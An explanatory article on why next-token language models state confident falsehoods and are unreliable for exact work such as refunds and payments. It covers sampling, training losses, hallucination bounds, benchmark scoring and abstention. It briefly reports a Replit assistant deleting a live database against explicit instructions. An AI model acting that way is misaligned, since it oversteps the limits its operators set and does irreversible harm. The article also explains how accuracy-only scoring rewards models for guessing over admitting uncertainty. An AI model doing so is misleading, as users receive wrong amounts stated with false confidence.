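# Why language models that predict the next token are unreliable for exact, high-stakes work, and where they are useful as assistants

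## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around these models, which write answers by repeating that calculation and adding one piece at a time. A common and partly correct objection to using them for bookkeeping, payments and similar work is that a program that picks likely words should not handle exact amounts. Judging which part is correct requires knowing how the models write and what their developers train them to do.

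### Tokens and probabilities

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives an English average of about three-quarters of a word per token, so 1,000 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Words in many other languages are split into more tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title that is split into 27 tokens.

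The same book gives a small example. After the words "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The network computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A language model produces text by predicting the next token over and over. Suppose someone asks an assistant who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of the question, splits the whole text into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers and runs the lists through the network. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, with "Charles" presumably near the top. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network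 again, so each token it picks becomes part of the input for all the later ones. After "Charles", "Darwin" is very likely. The loop stops when the model produces a special end marker. This process is called next-token prediction, or autoregressive generation. The basic loop has no step that looks up the answer in a store of facts.

The probability of a whole text follows from the product rule. It is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

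P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

### A refund of how much?

In an invented example, a model given the unfinished sentence "The refund on your order comes to $" assigns a probability of 0.6 to the token "42", 0.3 to "45" and 0.1 to "24". The software must still use some rule to choose one of these tokens.

Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so it writes "42" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Most systems that sample also have a setting, the temperature, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) describes this as raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then dividing by the total so that they add up to 1 again. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities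 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total of 0.46 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Token | Greedy choice | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | always | 60% | 78% |
| 45 | never | 30% | 20% |
| 24 | never | 10% | 2% |

Now suppose the correct refund, according to the shop's records, is $45. Greedy choice gives the customer the wrong amount every time. Sampling gives the right amount three times in ten at temperature 1 and only two times in ten at temperature 0.5. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable by favouring the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. This reduces errors when that answer is right and increases them when it is wrong.

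Greedy choice can also miss the most probable complete text. Suppose the amounts include cents, and the most likely ending after "42" is ".50", with probability 0.45, while the most likely ending after "45" is ".00", with probability 0.95. By the product rule, $42.50 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and $45.00 has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The most probable complete amount is $45.00, but greedy choice misses it because it selects "42" first. Trauger and Tewari prove that, even with perfectly correct next-token probabilities, any method guaranteed to find the best complete text in every case takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

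They also find that only a deterministic rule can be optimal when the user wants one correct answer, but that the software has to sample to produce text as varied as human writing. Jurafsky and Martin report that sampling is the usual method for large models, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling suits conversation better than bookkeeping, but users cannot always change this default. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer no temperature setting. Where the setting exists, reducing it to zero still leaves some variation between runs.

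### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web; for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, it was more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token:

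loss = −log P(next token in the document | the tokens before it)

If a training document contained the refund sentence and continued it with "42", the loss would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.51; with "24", it would be about 2.30. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. During this stage the network always predicts from the document's own earlier words, but in use it has to build on what it has already written.

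The "true" next token is only the one that appears in the training document, even if it is wrong. Suppose the writer of the document mistyped $42 as $24. The network's sensible guess then receives the high loss, 2.30, and training shifts probability towards the typing error. The loss formula uses only the probability of a token and has no term for whether the resulting sentence is correct. Jurafsky and Martin also conclude that this kind of training has no way to enforce truth.

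Pretraining teaches a model some facts. To give a high probability to "2" after "The square root of 4 is", or to "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", a network has to learn some arithmetic and some literary history. Where the training documents are mostly right and repeat each other, likely text is usually true. It is more often false about details that appear once or never in those documents, such as what one shop owes one customer. The model can still fluently state an amount, and researchers call a plausible false statement made with confidence a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares pretraining to autocomplete, but adds that later training stages aim to correct such errors.

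### What later training adds

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example from OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of web text, but it doesn't answer the request. Post-training is the set of later stages that train the model to answer.

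Training a model to be an assistant usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on many requests paired with good responses. Developers still use the next-token loss but apply it only to the response. In preference alignment, people or another model instead choose between two candidate answers, and training makes the chosen answer more probable and the other less so. This brings the faults of human judgment into training. In one widely used set of comparisons, the winning answer to a question about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie falsely states that all processed foods in bottles are "smoothies". Sharpton and colleagues add that training on human ratings makes models inclined to agree with their users.

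Reasoning models go through a further stage of training that does reward correct answers. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let it write out its working at length, and reward it when the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that skipped instruction tuning and rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and a fixed answer format, but not for imitating human solutions. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. Models of late 2026 are much more capable, but the experiment isolates the effect of the reward. The same model answered 30.3% of questions correctly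 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which suggests a limit of this training, since working at length is of little use when a model never learned the fact.

An agent is a model that acts through other software over many steps. The model writes a command, such as a database search. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the only technical difference from an ordinary assistant is that the model can produce actions as well as tokens. An agent with access to the shop's records could look up the order before writing the amount, which should move nearly all the probability to "45". It could also write "42" into a refund command, and the shop would pay out $42. Sharpton and colleagues similarly argue that tools change the kinds of errors a model makes but don't eliminate errors, since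 the model can misread a source it has found or run incorrect code.

"It only predicts the next token" fairly describes how today's mainstream systems write. The same loop produces a reasoning model's working and an agent's payment command. The phrase is out of date as a description of training, because developers now also train the systems towards preferred answers and correct answers. It also proves less about errors than people tend to assume. The product rule holds for any text, including the work of a flawless bookkeeper who typed one token at a time and put all the probability on the right token at every step. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't force mistakes, which depend on the probabilities that training has produced and on how the software chooses among them.

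### Accuracy, reliability and high stakes

The strongest models of late 2026 have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Such a system can still be unreliable, because reliability and accuracy are separate properties.

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system does correctly on average. Reliability means doing a task correctly every time, under small changes, with failures that people can foresee and limit. Rabanser and colleagues, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, split it into four parts:

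- consistency: the same result when the same task runs again
- robustness: steady performance when someone rewords the request or a tool fails
- predictability: confidence that matches actual success
- safety: limited harm when something does go wrong

Two agents can both have 60% accuracy but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. The researchers score consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. An office could use the first agent by learning which tasks not to give it. Averages also don't show how serious the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

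Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is never wrong would be reliable, but say current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. In the customer-service test, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The evidence is fairly thin, since it covers two benchmarks, one of them with only 26 usable tasks, and newer models have come out since.

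In exact, high-stakes work, there is one right answer, an error does far more harm than a right answer does good, and actions are hard to undo. Unlike a bank balance, which has one right value, a sentence has many good translations, and a reader can judge a slightly clumsy one and still use it.

Kalai and colleagues calculate when a model should answer rather than say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the model should answer whenever p is above 50%, so it would give the 60% guess of "42". If an error loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Suppose an automatic payment saves a clerk two minutes when it is right but takes over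 three hours to correct when it is wrong. The loss is then about 99 times the gain, so the threshold is about 99%.

Some actions are hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. They judge that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch a bad sentence in a draft before it goes out, but still be unacceptable working alone. The same job can be suitable or unsuitable for a model depending on what the model is allowed to do. Sorting a month's expenses into categories has one right answer per item, but mistakes are easy to correct until somebody files the accounts. If the model can also file the return and pay the tax, all three features apply.

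## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

In November 2025, researchers asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude gave an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from, which a careful human assistant would have offered.

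Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers to two causes. Pretraining leads a model to make some false statements even if the training text contains none. Later training leaves many of them in place because most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know".

A language model's guesses can sound confident because the reader sees the words but not the probabilities behind them. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates about the same probability. The software draws one of them, perhaps 15 June, and the sentence reads exactly as it would if the model had given that date a probability of 99.9%. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although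 the correct date is in autumn.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

Pretrained models rarely misspell a word, yet they invent dates and titles. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by comparing generating valid text with classifying a given text as valid or invalid. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify it, based on the probability the model assigns to the text. If the training data hold too little information to classify texts reliably, the model will also generate errors, and an inequality links the rate of these errors to the rate of misclassification.

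Each text in a finite set of plausible texts belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. All the training documents come from V, so they contain no false statements. After pretraining, the model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to the texts in E, which is how often sampling from it would produce an error.

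Now build a test. Half of the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the source of the training data. The other half are errors picked from E at random, all equally likely. The model's verdict on a text is "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of wrong verdicts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

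error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts with a "valid" verdict and the total probability of the same texts in the distribution that the training data came from.

The proof treats the two ways of giving a wrong verdict separately:

- **Accepting an error.** The model gives such a text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, since the errors share half the test equally. The model therefore writes it more than twice as often as it occurs in the test.
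- **Rejecting a valid text.** Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 10% of the source of the training data, and so 5% of the test. The model also gives about 10% of its own probability, to within δ, to texts that it rejects. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest falls on errors.

A single birthday illustrates the inequality. Suppose the date never appears in the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It therefore classifies the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the right date, and since each group makes up half the test, the misclassification rate is 1/2.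 No response is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The error rate must then be at least 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears in many documents, so the model puts nearly all the probability on the right date. The misclassification rate is then close to zero, and the inequality permits a model with no errors.

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates, names and amounts. For yes-or-no questions it is too large for the inequality to be useful, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple choice. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would lower the loss.

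Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples. OpenAI's plain-language summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label millions of them as cats or dogs, but no algorithm, however advanced, can learn to label them with each pet's birthday.

The proof covers any system that fits a probability distribution to a body of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. The errors come from the goal of pretraining, which is to match the text as a whole from a limited sample of it. "Autocomplete" therefore describes the source of the problem only if the word refers to that goal rather than to adding one token after another.

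### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from a simple count. Go through the training examples and find the share whose question has an answer exactly once in the data. With at least 99% probability, a pretrained model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model should state a false birthday at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. Country capitals all appear many times, the share seen once is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

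The number of facts that appear only once in the training data matters, even though a model could memorise them, because it helps estimate how much the data missed. Alan Turing devised the method. If a birdwatcher notes 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many facts seen once imply many facts never seen. Training gave the model no information about those unseen facts, so their answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training ended. Kalai and colleagues use this step to show that the model can't judge whether such an answer is correct any better than a coin toss. They also show that their minimum error rate is nearly exact, since a model that memorised every answer in its data and guessed evenly at the rest would be calibrated and would be wrong at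 about the rate of facts seen once.

The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which left out questions and "I don't know" responses. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier result by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then trained two sizes each of the neural networks T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once.

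Miao and Kearns also made some models miscalibrated on purpose. Late in training a small T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those facts. False statements fell by roughly 40%, which the inequality allows when δ grows, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants, late repetition made matters worse, and early repetition cut false statements by only 8–10%. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for a modern product, because the exact numbers changed a good deal with the model and the data. The two reviewers listed in the published version, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves.

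The once-seen result explains invented references to books and articles less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear several times in the training data, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute them instead to a model poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain miscounted letters in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is one. This explanation is plausible but much less precise than the first, because nobody can measure in advance how poorly a network will store a given kind of fact.

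### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of making up a birthday, and it does remove many false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the rest because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

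The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a model's confident falsehoods to the guesses of a pupil who answers every question on a multiple-choice exam. The comparison fits the tests given to finished models. The post also applies it to pretraining, where it fits badly because the loss penalizes a network for putting too much probability on the wrong token, so the best strategy is to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

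Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, so a made-up answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

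The results of two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions show how much the scoring matters. The last row of the table is right answers minus wrong answers.

| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The researchers then added a sentence to each question stating that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

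This evidence shows that common scores favour guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring. They reasonably assume that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their headline scores. *I-CALM* (2026) lists several training methods that developers can use without waiting for the leaderboards to change. These teach models to abstain, either by adding a "don't know" output or by rewarding them for declining at the right time.

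### When an answer is worth giving

A better score has to take account of what an error costs. If a wrong answer loses L for every point that a right one earns, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold given earlier,

t = L/(1 + L)

Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), so the confidence needed to justify answering, t, is also 0 and every guess is worthwhile. For the automatic payment, where the penalty L is 99, t is 99%.

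Suppose an office gives a model 1,000 invoices to pay. The model has a 99.9% chance of paying each of 900 routine invoices correctly, and a 95% chance for each of the other 100, which have smudged totals or unfamiliar suppliers. If it pays everything, it gets about 994 right and 6 wrong, and with L = 99 it scores an average of 994.1 − 5.9 × 99 = 410 points. If it pays only the routine invoices and passes the rest to a clerk, it gets about 899 right and 1 wrong, for an average of 899.1 − 0.9 × 99 = 810 points. Abstaining on a tenth of the invoices nearly doubles the model's value to the office, but lowers its score on an accuracy leaderboard from 99.4% to 89.9%.

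The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the true success rate on the routine invoices were 98.5% instead of 99.9%, the model would make 13.5 errors among them on average and score 886.5 − 13.5 × 99 = −450. Overestimating the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, which is too little to notice in casual use, would turn a large gain into a large loss.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

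Many researchers have proposed penalties for wrong answers, and some school exams have long used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Users want a best guess in some settings and caution in others, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. The rubric can instead reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, either deducting 3 points for an error or giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident.

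*Evaluating large language models for accuracy* reports a February 2026 experiment on whether a leaderboard would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, a two-answer consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if they don't, the user gets "I don't know". The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 (listed as GPT-5.2 in the paper's code notes), xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

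The table gives the results without and with the check. The first two columns of results come from questions that did not mention scoring, and the wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores. The last column comes from questions that stated the equivalent of a 1-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
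| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every stated penalty. This included a penalty of zero, because the researchers then had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

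The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the question made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The researchers did not test a penalty of 99, and SimpleQA would be poorly suited to it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, which is too many to establish whether a model is right 99% of the time.

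The consistency check also misses errors that a model repeats. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) separates arbitrary errors from consistent ones. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant on one try and a wrong one on the next, and comparing the answers exposes the error. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data gives the same wrong answer both times and passes the check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise warns that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. In bookkeeping, a model that always puts one kind of expense in the wrong category would pass the check every month.

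### Are these errors inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that their analysis proves hallucination can't be cured, though many readers have taken it that way. Illinois Tech's library guide for students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites the preprint and describes hallucinations as inevitable. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The inequality doesn't rule this system out, because the system's δ is large. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training data.

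Nothing forces a deployed system to state falsehoods, because it can always abstain when an answer is doubtful. But a useful assistant must also answer most of the questions it can get right, and the more it abstains, the fewer of those it answers. The preprint cites proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. OpenAI adds that a model doesn't need to be large to recognise its limits. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The second case is more common in offices, because an office wouldn't use a model to process invoices if it couldn't handle them at all.

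Another objection is that the mathematics describes a world much simpler than the real one. The once-seen result assumes that answers are random, unrelated to each other and expressible in only one way. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a refund usually equals the price paid, so a model that has read the order confirmation can do far better than chance. Other simplifications lead the result to underestimate errors, because real training text contains mistakes that a model can repeat. The result is therefore better for identifying which facts are at risk than for forecasting how a particular product will perform.

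The scoring is also simplified. It has three outcomes, right, wrong and "I don't know", and treats all wrong answers alike, so a payment one cent short counts the same as a payment to the wrong company. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that people also express doubt by hedging or asking a question. In financial work, the sensible threshold would depend on each payment's amount and the chance of getting the money back.

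The most practical objection is that assistants can now search the web and look up records. A model that can read the customer's file doesn't need to have seen the refund in training, so it no longer matters how often the fact appeared there. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination, but reply that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive, and that search doesn't correct miscalculations. Both replies are sound, though they concern the harder cases that remain after a tool has handled the easy ones. For facts held in a database, giving the model access to the database improves accuracy more than any change to the scoring.

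### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers describe pretrained models as well calibrated and assistants as overconfident, but "calibrated" refers to two different properties. In a pretrained model, it means the probabilities match how often each continuation is correct. In the earlier refund example, the model gives "42" a probability of 0.6, "45" 0.3 and "24" 0.1. It is calibrated if, over many such cases, the three amounts are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

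Even a perfectly calibrated model makes many errors. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible refund amounts. If the software samples at temperature 1, the answer is right with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the model gives the wrong refund more than half the time. If the software always picks the most likely amount, the answer is right 60% of the time. In both cases the customer sees a single amount without its probability.

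Users of a deployed assistant need to know whether the answers it chooses to give are as reliable as they sound. Under what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, an assistant given a threshold t should answer when its chance of being right is above t and otherwise abstain or give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn". An auditor can check this by stating several thresholds and comparing the right and wrong answers at each. In the refund case, with a threshold of 75%, the assistant should decline to name an amount, although the underlying probabilities haven't changed.

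Kalai and colleagues conclude that a good assistant, trained not to hallucinate, ought to be poorly calibrated in the pretraining sense, because it no longer reproduces the spread of answers found in text. Current post-training disturbs the original probabilities without reliably stopping hallucination. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted in the preprint, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rates closely before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, blames scoring that treats "I don't know" as an error.

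A model can have a good calibration score for its stated confidence and still hallucinate. If it gave only wrong answers and attached 0% confidence to each, its score would be perfect. A careful reader would see the 0% and reject the answers, but a payment program that used them and ignored the confidence would send the wrong amount every time.

### Current hallucination rates

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed its main score to penalise wrong guesses, citing the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero, so L is 1. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share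 of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, rather than among all questions. The rest of the questions it did not get right are abstentions and partial answers.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top score of 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon's is 11%.

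A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if it knows very little.

In the published figures, Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. When it didn't have the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is more accurate, but Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many, Carbon would still score about 17, while Fable 5.1 would score about −130.

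Some leaderboards now count this difference. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes a snapshot from 2 November 2026 in which Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although accuracy still counts for twice as much as not hallucinating.

Fable 5.1 was right in about 76% of the answers it chose to give, and Carbon in 93%, both well below the 99% that the payment example requires. The test consists of hard questions that models must answer from memory, so these figures don't predict how often an agent with access to the accounts would pay the wrong amount. But they show that leading models still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined, a difference that a buyer who looks only at accuracy will miss.

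## Why exact answers are harder than fluent ones

A shop can tell a customer about a refund in many acceptable ways, such as "We have refunded your order" or "Your refund is on its way." A model can divide its probability among dozens of such sentences, and whichever one the software draws will be acceptable. But only one refund amount is right, and any probability the model gives to another amount is a chance of error. Likewise, only one of the 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers is correct.

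The pretraining loss weights every token equally, and in a 300-word letter of about 400 tokens, perhaps two state the amount. A model can therefore lower its average loss a lot by learning how such letters usually read, but only slightly more by learning to work out the amount. The loss also does not depend on how far off a wrong amount is. If the right token is "45" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 is on "44" or "900".

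### Digits and letters inside tokens

Tokens make exact work harder because a network receives each one as a list of numbers that does not show which characters it contains. For example, a system that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into "123" and "4" but keeps 567 whole. A person adding these numbers on paper would line up the 4 with the 7, but in the model's input the 4 is its own token and the 7 is part of "567". The network therefore has to learn from examples which digits each token contains and the place value of each digit.

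Tokenization also obscures the letters in words, but models learn most spellings anyway. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right. The models were less reliable at counting letters. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 is much more common in ordinary text than 29, so hidden letters are only part of the explanation.

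### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can give a sum without writing any working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They mapped which features influence which others in producing an answer, then tested such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first traced the addition mechanism in a companion paper on the method.

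To add 36 and 59, the model makes two calculations in parallel. The first is a rough estimate, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second uses only the last digits, and a feature for 6 + 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table, leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then writes 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

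The rough estimate has to fall within five of the true sum for the answer to be right. If the true sum were 95 and the estimate came out at 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten despite having the right last digit. The paper does not report such a case, but the mechanism suggests that a wrong sum could look quite plausible.

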